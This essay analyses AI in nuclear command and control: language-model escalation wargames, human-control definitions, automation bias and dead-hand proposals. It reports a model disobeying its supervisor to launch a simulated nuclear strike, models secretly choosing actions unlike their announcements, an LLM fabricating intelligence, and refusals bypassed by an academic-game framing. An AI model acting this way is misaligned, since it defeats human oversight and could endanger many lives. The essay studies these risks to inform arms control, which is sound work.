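The early work on escalation by language models is now mainly of historical interest. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns. The countries could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, among other actions. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some extent. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare, but the escalation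 was often sudden and hard to predict.

A later experiment with 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, gave similar results, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Better reasoning did not remove the problem, and in some simulations a model disobeyed its supervisor's orders and launched a nuclear strike.

Payne's simulations were longer and more detailed. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, through a crisis over alliances, resources, the fear of a first strike or the survival of a regime. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose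 an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation made some actions more extreme than the player had intended. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

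Deadlines seemed to strongly affect how GPT-5.2 played. In games without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use only 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of them. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Even so, a test without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look far more restrained than it was.

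The rules also encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that refused to make concessions was partly playing the game well. The 95% figure is therefore poor evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models in a role somewhat closer to that of an adviser. They wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend a course of action for a named country. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended a nuclear threat much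 more often, in up to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked such a model once could receive a recommendation to threaten nuclear war without knowing that asking again might have produced a much milder one. A consistent model isn't necessarily safe either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

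The answers also depended on details that an official might not think about. Nuclear threats and strikes made up 31% of the recommendations when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real policy differences, but a difference caused by the language of the prompt is harder to defend. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last round of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and retaliation was impossible. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A government should not rely on a model's refusals as a safeguard.

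In these experiments, models behaved differently from one another, and a deadline, a change of language or chance could alter a model's recommendation. The experiments cannot show how often bad advice would lead to a bad decision, because none of them included a real leader who could question the advice, consult other people or ignore it. Jensen and colleagues also left out options that a sensible adviser might well recommend, such as sending private messages to the other side or requesting more information. A model that a government had set up with its own instructions and documents might also behave differently from those tested.

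There is also very little human data to compare the models with. Jensen and colleagues did not test their scenarios on human experts. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive, but the game had no nuclear options. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrains people, but he also notes that nobody knows how human leaders would behave under the worst pressure, since no crisis between great powers has led to nuclear use.

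### Could AI catch false alarms that people miss?

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it could make false alarms less dangerous. A program can check a display against data from every radar and satellite in seconds, whereas the officers in 1979 needed several minutes. Those minutes would matter to a president with little time to decide. A program also doesn't panic or get tired.

This argument is strongest for signals that are real but harmless, like the moon's echo. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about signals that might have been missiles, and they judged fewer than 100 a year to be a possible threat to North America. Such records could help train a model to recognise harmless events, including some that a tired officer might misread.

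There is little public evidence that AI can catch false alarms in practice. The language-model experiments don't test this, because none of them gave a model any sensor data. The Cold War alarms provide only limited support, because a simple rule that compared the display with the sensors could have caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 without machine learning. A government could test the idea by running a model on recorded warning data and counting how many false alarms it caught. It would also need simulations to check that the model did not dismiss real attacks.

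Even a large cut in false alarms might help less than it seems. In the illustrative calculation, a model that removed 90% of a single sensor's false alarms would raise the chance that an alarm was real from about 1% to about 9%. A second, independent sensor would raise it to 99.9%. AI could therefore be valuable as an additional check if crews could still see what each sensor had detected. But if it replaced those separate readings with a single assessment, it could remove far more protection than it added.

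## What does human control have to mean in practice?

Governments have promised human control of nuclear weapons without agreeing on what a person must be able to do. In October 2025 Su and colleagues found that states use the terms "human in the loop", "human on the loop", "human control" and "meaningful human control" without a shared definition of any of them. States have also not specified which actions, from the first warning to a launch, a person must oversee. According to the Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations*, no talks on applying or enforcing the principle of human control were under way in September 2026.

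### Four terms

The terms are easier to compare if each is defined by what the person can do and when.

| Term | What the person can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve or refuse an action | Before the system acts, because it cannot continue without approval |
| Human on the loop | Stop an action | After the system has begun to act |
| Human control | Anything from approving each step to writing the system's rules | At any point, possibly years earlier |
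| Meaningful human control | Understand, question and change what the system proposes, or refuse it | Before the action, with enough time to do all of this |

Keeping a human "on the loop", supervising a system with the power to stop it, offers little protection at the moment of launch because nobody can call back a missile. If the launch procedure takes two minutes and the supervisor needs three to understand what is happening, the supervisor cannot stop it in time. This kind of supervision makes more sense for a program that reroutes messages around a broken link, where a person can undo a mistake.

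"Human control" is the loosest term. A government could claim it even for a dead hand, on the grounds that people wrote its launch conditions and switched it on. "Meaningful human control", a phrase from international talks on autonomous weapons, is stricter. Su and colleagues report that those talks emphasise accountability, judgement and the capacity to intervene, but that states interpret these ideas very differently.

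Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" also need to be tied to a specific action. A country's leaders could truthfully say that there was a human in the loop if a person was in the loop for launching missiles, even if a person was only on the loop for raising the alert level and nobody checked how software sorted the sensor data.

### Approving a launch without controlling it

In a hypothetical scenario, two nuclear-armed countries are already fighting a conventional war. One keeps missiles in silos and could launch them under attack only if its leader decided within 23 minutes of the first enemy launch.

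At minute 1, a satellite detects what look like launches. Software holds back the warning until it is 95% confident, a threshold its designers chose to spare leaders false alarms. It reaches the threshold at minute 9. By then it has processed 60 reports, and it passes nine of them to the duty officers. It leaves out a report from a radar that should have detected the missiles but found nothing. The software discounted this reading because the radar had a history of faults.

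The officers ask the software to explain its assessment, and it gives a clear answer based on the same nine reports. The leader joins the conference at minute 16. The software has compared eleven responses and displays the three it ranks highest, all of them nuclear strikes. Waiting ranked fifth because the designers had programmed the software to put a high value on saving the silo-based missiles. The briefing ends at minute 20. The leader asks two questions, chooses the second option and approves it at minute 22.

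A human was in the loop, and the leader could have refused. But refusing would have meant rejecting the only available account of events, with three minutes left and no evidence against it. The radar reading would have been a good reason to wait, but the leader never heard about it. Each of the designers' choices would probably have looked sensible in a peacetime review.

An article in War on the Rocks (2026) calls part of this problem the "triage trap", in which software filters the options before a commander starts to weigh them. Military rules about who may decide don't prevent this, because they assume that the commander can see the alternatives. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes militaries' hope that people will leave technical details to the system and spend more time on strategic choices. The missing radar track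 in the scenario was one of those details.

Showing the leader everything would not solve the problem. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could also overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. Reading sixty unsorted reports could use up the leader's time to decide, just as waiting for slow software could.

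Something similar may already have happened outside the nuclear chain of command. *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, recounts a September 2026 CNN report about a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters. That spring, American forces received information that the ship was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and armed troops took off to board it. Minutes before the operation began, officials who were still looking for corroboration discovered that a language model had invented the claim, apparently after combining classified intercepts with material from the internet. The article credits the human in the loop, but it seems more accurate to credit the officials who kept checking, because a commander with only the model's report could have approved the boarding.

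Some writers think the danger to nuclear decisions is overstated because leaders guard their authority. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to hand over important decisions, and points out that China's system reserves the launch order for one man. This is good reason to doubt that any leader would let a machine give the order. But the leader in the scenario handed over no authority, and a leader who trusts few people might see even fewer competing reports.

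### How readily do people accept a machine's advice?

The duty officers might have found the radar reading if they had doubted the software. In a 2022 experiment, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults from nine countries, including all five nuclear-weapon states, respond to advice from software. The Chinese and Russian participants all lived in cities.

Participants had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft with a limit of seven or ten seconds and with some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described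 the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, and this tendency was weaker among those who knew more.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. After receiving advice, the cadets changed their answers 14% of the time, compared with 23% for the other group. The researchers concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias. They thought military education and exposure to AI might be the reason, but acknowledged that they could not prove it.

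Those two percentages combine good advice with bad, and advice from the AI with advice from the human analyst, so they don't measure automation bias directly. But they allow a rough estimate of how often participants changed their answers when the advice contradicted them. Suppose a participant's first answer is right with probability *p*, and half of all the advice is wrong, as the design implies. Correct advice contradicts a wrong first answer, and incorrect advice contradicts a right one. The chance of a contradiction is therefore ½(1 − *p*) + ½*p* = ½, whatever the participant's skill. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser supported, the cadets changed their answers in about 28% of disagreements and the public in about 46%.

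This large gap may have little to do with attitudes to AI. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is usually right has more reason to resist advice than someone who is guessing. Average trust in AI was also almost the same in both groups, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1. But the cadets were much less likely to agree that AI is more accurate than people, so scepticism may have played some part.

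The comparison has other weaknesses. The two surveys took place three years apart, the cadets all attended one American institution, and cadets are not experienced warning officers. Recognising an aircraft in ten seconds is also very different from judging whether a nuclear war has begun. The study is still useful because it suggests that people resist bad advice better when they can do the task themselves.

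Too little trust in a machine can be just as deadly as too much. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The researchers call this error algorithm aversion.

More accurate software will not necessarily reduce operators' over-reliance on it. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A warning system that performs well for years could therefore leave its operators badly prepared for a failure.

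### Epistemic capture

In a September 2026 speech, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan warned of "epistemic capture", a danger that he attributed to the most advanced AI models and considers more insidious than automation bias (Shanahan 2026, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*). He also warned that AI could shape "what commanders believe to be true". "Epistemic capture" therefore seems to describe people who have come to depend on AI for their understanding of the world, including the knowledge they would use to check it.

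Suppose an officer spends two years reading a model's summaries of a rival's military exercises, and the model consistently describes the exercises as rehearsals for a first strike. The model then reports that the rival is preparing a real strike. The officer carefully compares the report with everything she knows about the rival and finds that it fits. She has avoided automation bias, but her comparison is not a fully independent check, because much of what she knows came from the same model.

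The aircraft experiment could not have detected this problem. Participants looked at a picture and formed their own opinion before they received any advice, so they always had independent evidence. To test for epistemic capture, a government could give the same raw intelligence to two teams, one that had worked with the model for a year and one that had not, and compare their conclusions.

A leader's own beliefs could make the problem worse. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may return leaders' assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". A president who already expected an attack might ask leading questions, get answers that supported the suspicion, and treat them as confirmation.

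Human advisers have always shaped what leaders believe, and sometimes they have been badly wrong. But intelligence agencies often disagree, and a leader can notice that. If every agency relied on the same model, they might agree only because they shared it. Shanahan's concern is plausible, but the effect has not yet been measured.

### Six conditions for effective control

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Six conditions would make the principle specific enough to test whether a government complies with it: enough time, information sources independent of the AI's output, training, authority to refuse, no penalty for refusing, and a record that others can review.

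"Enough time" should be measured from when a person first sees the evidence. In the scenario, eight minutes passed between the satellite's detection and the warning to the officers. France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in 2022 to allow leaders "sufficient time", and Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, think this implies some restraint in adopting AI. It could also imply restraint in launching. An attack from a nearby submarine might leave about eight minutes for all the steps leading to a decision. If checking the evidence takes ten, a government that respected the condition would have to wait for the attack to land. By waiting, Russia or the United States could lose its silo-based missiles.

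Officers can check the AI independently only if at least one sensor reading reaches them without passing through it. A second language model is a weak check if it receives only the first model's summary.

Training has to cover both the software and the task. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. But *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, warns that attention can fade when people only monitor displays and that their skills can decay. An officer might know exactly how the software fails but no longer be able to read a radar track without it. Regular practice with the software switched off would help. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a report from the think tank IAPS, recommends training commanders and technical staff as well as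 operators. This matters because a leader who never attends an exercise may not know what to ask.

Authority to refuse is hard to reconcile with the "always" half of the always/never requirement. A government that relies on deterrence will not let every launch crew decide whether to obey the leader. But it could let a warning officer reject the AI's assessment, or pass it on marked as unconfirmed, without giving that officer any power over the leader's order.

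An officer's authority to dismiss a warning means little if using it can end their career. Officers who pass on a false alarm have usually followed the checklist, but dismissing a real attack would be a catastrophic mistake, so their safest choice is to pass everything on. A rule against punishing officers who dismiss warnings in good faith would reduce this pressure, though it could not remove the fear of being wrong.

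A useful record would include what the software received, what it left out, which options it ranked and how long each person had to respond. China might find a record-keeping requirement relatively easy to accept, because its 2021 position paper on military AI proposed that every state create a mechanism for holding people accountable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for all nuclear-armed countries to review their safeguards with AI in mind, and those reviews would need these records.

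A state could publish something about each condition without giving away how its command system works.

| Condition | How to test it | What a state could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Measure in exercises how long people have between first seeing the evidence and the deadline | That a minimum exists and how often exercises met it, but not the number of minutes, which could help an enemy plan a fast attack |
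| Independent sources | Give crews false AI output and see whether they can disprove it with other data | That at least one source always bypasses the AI, but not which one |
| Training | Have crews assess simulated attacks with and without the software | The hours and subjects required, but not the simulations |
| Authority to refuse | Check whether written procedures let officers reject an assessment, and whether they do so in exercises | The rule and the level of command it covers, but not the procedures for authenticating orders |
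| No penalty for refusing | Compare the later careers of officers who rejected AI output with those of officers who accepted it | The rule that protects officers and how they can appeal |
| Reviewable record | Ask outsiders with security clearance to reconstruct an exercise from the logs | Who reviews the logs and how often, but not their contents |

Crews should practise with false output only on equipment not connected to the live warning system, because test data appeared on the real displays in 1979.

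An article in War on the Rocks proposes a different standard. A government would estimate the probability that a particular combination of AI and other systems would cause an accidental launch, and keep that probability below an acceptable limit, instead of relying on a human in the loop. This focuses on the outcome that matters, but nobody has enough data on accidental launches to calculate the probability with much confidence. Exercises could supply part of the missing evidence, such as how often crews catch a planted error, so the six conditions and the numerical limit could be used together.

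### How precise does an agreement need to be?

Critics of a strict definition can argue that the five states will never agree on one, and that a vague promise is better than none. A minimum of ten minutes would be easy for a British submarine force to meet but might rule out some American and Russian war plans. Even friendly governments have struggled with the subject. The United States removed the nuclear promise from its 2023 declaration on military AI after consultations with allies suggested that the issue needed "much more discussion", as Su, Chernavskikh and Wan recount. A short, vague promise also has some practical value, because officials can cite it when they object to a dangerous proposal inside their own government, and diplomats can build on it.

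Rivals could use the same words for different practices. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who takes part in a long-running US–China dialogue on AI, wants the two countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control" for this reason, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. One government might take "human control" to mean that officers must confirm every warning from independent data, while the other only requires its leader to approve the launch. Each might assume that the other follows the same practice as it does. In a crisis, the first government could then trust its rival's warning system far more than it should. If it later learned the truth, it might conclude that the rival had cheated, even though the two had never agreed on a specific practice.

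Recent diplomacy has not reduced this risk. Shanahan had hoped that Presidents Trump and Xi would begin turning the principle into concrete measures when they met in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that China's account of the meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The statement covers far more technology than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but it does not identify any action that a person must control.

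The five states could avoid some of this difficulty by keeping their common promise short and separately publishing how each meets the six conditions. None would have to accept another's definition. A government might still exaggerate or leave a condition blank. But if it left "independent sources" blank, its rivals would know what specifically to ask about, which they wouldn't from the words "human control" alone.

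## Which uses might be judged unacceptable?

Seven uses of AI are the likeliest candidates for a ban. In rough order from the most to the least widely rejected, they are:

1. AI that decides on a nuclear launch or carries one out
2. a dead hand that retaliates when it cannot reach the leadership
3. predelegation triggered by an AI assessment
4. attack assessment with no independent human check
5. language models or agents that recommend nuclear options to leaders
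6. models that keep learning while in service
7. a single AI layer shared by supposedly independent warning channels

The order is based on official statements and expert proposals, and it is less certain towards the bottom, where governments have said very little. Expert writing tends to be negative about AI in general. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, used a chatbot to search for work published since 2022 and found mostly negative views. But he excluded articles by the US military or about its views, which left out some of the people most likely to be in favour.

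Su and colleagues suggested in March 2025 that states could set red lines for both the extent and the type of AI integration. For example, states could limit the extent by banning launches by any AI system, and the type by banning language models.

### AI that decides on a launch or carries one out

If software could launch missiles by itself, no officer could catch a false alarm, such as the moon being mistaken for an attack, and nobody could call the missiles back. In a 2023 report for the European Leadership Network, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini inferred from public sources that all five states consider complete automation of nuclear decisions unacceptable. In 2025, Shanahan saw a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch.

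None of the five governments publicly defends this use, but the word "executing" could also cover routine automation. Missiles have steered themselves by fixed rules for decades, and machines relay launch orders. A workable ban would allow these functions but prohibit software that starts a launch without a valid human order or changes the order on its way to the crews.

### What Perimeter left to people

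Published accounts of Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand of the 1980s, differ on whether a person had to act before the missiles flew.

According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Perimeter did nothing until someone activated it. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. In the last step, according to *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), three officers in the bunker were to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and set off the launch of all the remaining Soviet missiles.

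On this account, someone in authority decided whether to activate the system, and the officers in the bunker decided whether to fire the command rockets. Between those two decisions, the equipment applied fixed rules to two factual questions, without machine learning.

Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes Perimeter as a system that would have launched everything by itself once its sensors detected the flashes and radioactivity of an attack. More detailed accounts include officers, so that version seems more likely, but all the accounts are second-hand. Perimeter probably still exists in some form. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander later said it had been improved.

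A single accidental detonation near Moscow might have satisfied both of Perimeter's tests, because a nuclear explosion can also cut communications. Only the three officers could then have prevented a full retaliation, and they would have known very little about what had happened above ground.

The existing promises of human control would rule out a fully automatic dead hand, but probably not one with officers in it. Russia promised "decisive human involvement" in March 2026 and could say that the officers provide it. Russia would also have a reason to resist a stricter ban, because a dead hand makes killing the leadership less useful to an attacker. ChinaTalk's summary of its conversation with Vaddi and McGuire includes the argument that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command, but Russia does.

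### The case for an American dead hand

*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that the United States was running out of time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. A RAND engineer quoted in the article said a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes, and stealthy cruise missiles are hard to track.

They considered three remedies that did not involve automation. The United States could make its missiles mobile so that more would survive, but it would have to absorb a first strike and accept the deaths of many Americans. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, an option they called antithetical to American values. Or it could place nuclear missiles near its rivals to frighten them into arms control, which would fail if even one refused to negotiate.

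The remaining option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and order forces to carry one out. Such a system would go well beyond Perimeter because it would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, without needing to wait for an explosion.

Lowther and McGiffin themselves wrote that AI's failures were numerous, and that a program could not learn nuclear war through repeated play, as one had learned the board game Go. Their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, whichever remedy the country chose. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, admitted that the response to their article had been mostly critical and that its title had been deliberately provocative.

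*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, the pair's follow-up in War on the Rocks five years after the original article, sets out a more detailed design. A newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the pre-selected response that best fitted it. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a response and authorise the launch. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on every assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

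Requiring the algorithms to agree is a sensible precaution, but it would help less than it seems to, because they would probably make similar mistakes if they all learned what an attack looks like from similar simulations. The requirement would also slow some responses. If five algorithms each recognise 99% of real attacks and their errors are independent, all five will recognise the same attack only about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951). In the other 5% of attacks, the system would have to wait for a person, which is the delay that automatic mode is supposed to remove.

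In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputed the premise that warning time was collapsing. Russia's Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres towards its target, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but cannot reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. The danger from cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington is real but not new.

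O'Brien also argued that an automated system would fail when it was most needed. A rival would feed false data to its sensors before a war and destroy many of them once the war began. A nuclear command system would therefore lack the complete and reliable information that a Go program has about the board. If its designers made it ignore missing and contradictory data, it might respond to a real attack no better than people would. He preferred mobile command posts, backup infrastructure and an aircraft that could keep the president in the air for longer.

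Horowitz, whom Field interviewed, objected more simply that the United States can tolerate some loss of warning time because it can already retaliate after a surprise attack. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike means a first strike has already landed. They are right, but automation could prevent the first strike only by deterring it, which submarines at sea already do. Their argument is stronger for a country whose weapons might not survive an attack.

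Their criticism that American presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises deserves attention even if their proposal is rejected. A president would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons without having practised making that decision. Rehearsals would solve this problem without any automation.

### Automated threats

In the later article, Lowther and McGiffin suggested that a president could switch the system to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary. They hoped this would encourage restraint. But a government that had just invaded its neighbour could make the same announcement to keep others from intervening.

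Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such a threat would work. Their reasoning comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A program would carry it out anyway unless its designers had coded it not to.

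In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin would make the final decision himself, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

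The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the two studies of the public, each person read one version. The Members of Parliament read both, in random order, because there were too few to split into groups.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher if automated | Higher if automated | About 39% in both versions |
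| Support for defying the threat | Lower if automated | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower if automated |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | No significant difference |

In the 2023 study, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the ordinary one. Automation therefore made the threat somewhat more effective, but between 42% and 47% still supported defying Putin. The effect on support was less clear in the 2024 study, possibly because its milder wording did not say that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide.

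The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they thought Russia equally likely to use nuclear weapons in both versions. If the threat worked on them, it did not do so by making nuclear use seem more likely, as the theory predicts. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

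The study has other limits. Most MPs are not nuclear experts, and none of the participants faced a real crisis. The researchers also told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system, which removed a doubt that would probably matter a great deal in practice, since a leader could claim to have switched one on without doing so. The researchers call their own evidence "somewhat inconsistent" and conclude that, given the MPs' result on credibility, the incentive to automate is somewhat limited. Their later summary for a wider audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), is less careful, because it reports that automated threats were more credible without mentioning that the MPs did not find them so.

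The same article says a country might still automate because it fears losing its leadership in a first strike, fears a rapid conventional defeat, or is already doing badly in a war. The first reason is the traditional argument for a dead hand. But a country losing a conventional war might want automation for coercion even if its ability to retaliate is fully secure, so better submarines would not remove that motive. A norm should therefore also cover threats to automate a launch, because such threats can coerce an opponent before anyone fires a missile.

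### Predelegation triggered by an AI assessment

Suppose launch authority passes to a general in a bunker when software indicates that a large attack is under way and that nobody can reach the leader. The general is human and can refuse, so this arrangement arguably satisfies the promise Biden and Xi made. But if the software is wrong, its error has moved the decision from a leader with advisers to an officer who may know only what the software reported.

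Predelegation is risky even without AI, because an officer with launch authority might use it without good reason. If an AI system triggers the predelegation, the officer might also receive that authority when nobody meant to grant it.

Hardly any proposal names the use of AI to trigger predelegation. States that fear a strike on their leadership would probably resist a ban on all predelegation, because it assures an enemy that killing the leader will not prevent retaliation. Britain has a related practice, the letters of last resort, in which each prime minister leaves sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. O'Brien recommended the same method to the United States. A ban on the AI trigger alone would not affect such letters, so it might be easier to negotiate.

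### Unchecked warnings and machine advice

If nobody checks an AI's attack assessment against other evidence, a leader could retaliate against an attack that never happened. The *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute and the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposes a second source of input wherever a state uses probabilistic AI to detect threats. In Saltini's tabletop exercises, experts from all five states similarly stressed the value of separate early-warning systems that do not all depend on the same AI data. Horowitz thinks even the United States and China might share an interest in agreements on human involvement in early warning.

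Human confirmation of an AI warning has to be a real check. Field describes a study in which pilots said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator, they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they remembered other evidence that had not existed. An officer confirming an AI warning could make the same mistake in good faith.

Nobody in this debate defends unchecked assessment as good in itself, though the automatic mode in the American dead-hand proposal would depend on it. The usual objection to a check is that it takes time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Scharre and Depp, War on the Rocks, 2024) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning. This is a good argument against banning AI from warning systems, but a rule requiring only an independent check would keep most of the benefit.

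Opinion is more divided on language models and agents that recommend nuclear options. In simulated crises, models have changed their recommendations because of small differences in wording, or for no apparent reason. In Saltini's exercises, participants trusted AI advice more when it agreed with what they already believed, so a recommendation to escalate would appeal most to a leader who already wanted to. An agent could also act on its own recommendation, for example by sending a message that raises a unit's alert level.

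Saltini wants a moratorium on this use. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) says that none of the main international initiatives adequately addresses the risks of AI decision support. Resistance would probably come from the armed forces. Saltini found official interest in AI for planning or command decisions in Britain, China, France and the United States, and Russian experts saw a use for it in planning retaliation. These sources show that a broad ban on "decision support" would meet opposition in all five capitals, but most of them are about AI in general, and they don't show that any of the five states wants a chatbot to propose nuclear strikes.

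A narrower ban would need to define "recommendation," because software that compares eleven responses and displays three influences the leader's choice about as much as software that names one. A rule that banned recommending options but allowed ranking them would be easy to evade.

### Models that keep learning, and shared AI layers

Most AI models stop learning once their developers finish training them, but some can continue to adjust as new data arrive. In a warning system, this would undermine all earlier testing, because the model in use would no longer be the one that passed the tests. A rival could also stage many harmless missile tests that resembled the start of an attack, gradually training the model to ignore a real attack.

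Even Lowther and McGiffin want AI with separate, limited functions that does not evolve, although their stated worry is that a system could become sentient, a much more remote danger than manipulation by a rival. Few others have discussed letting a system keep learning in service, so its low place on the list reflects neglect more than approval. A ban on this would be fairly easy to accept, because engineers could retrain a copy away from the live system, test it and then install it. That would address the best argument for continued learning, which is that a frozen model becomes outdated as rivals introduce new missiles and decoys.

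Militaries would give up much more under a ban on shared AI layers. A shared layer can remove most of the protection of having two sensors, but combining data from many sources is one of the main things militaries want from AI. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group list combining data among the ways AI can help detect threats, in the same document where they call for a second source of input.

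Both aims can be met if officers still receive the separate readings directly, so a ban would need to cover only arrangements in which every reading passes through the model first. Keeping separate channels means paying for equipment and crews that may seem redundant after years without a failure, so budget officials may resist this rule more than generals do.

### A threshold for a moratorium

Saltini's 2023 report offers a more systematic way to decide which uses to exclude. Her framework assesses the model and then where in nuclear command and control a state would use it.

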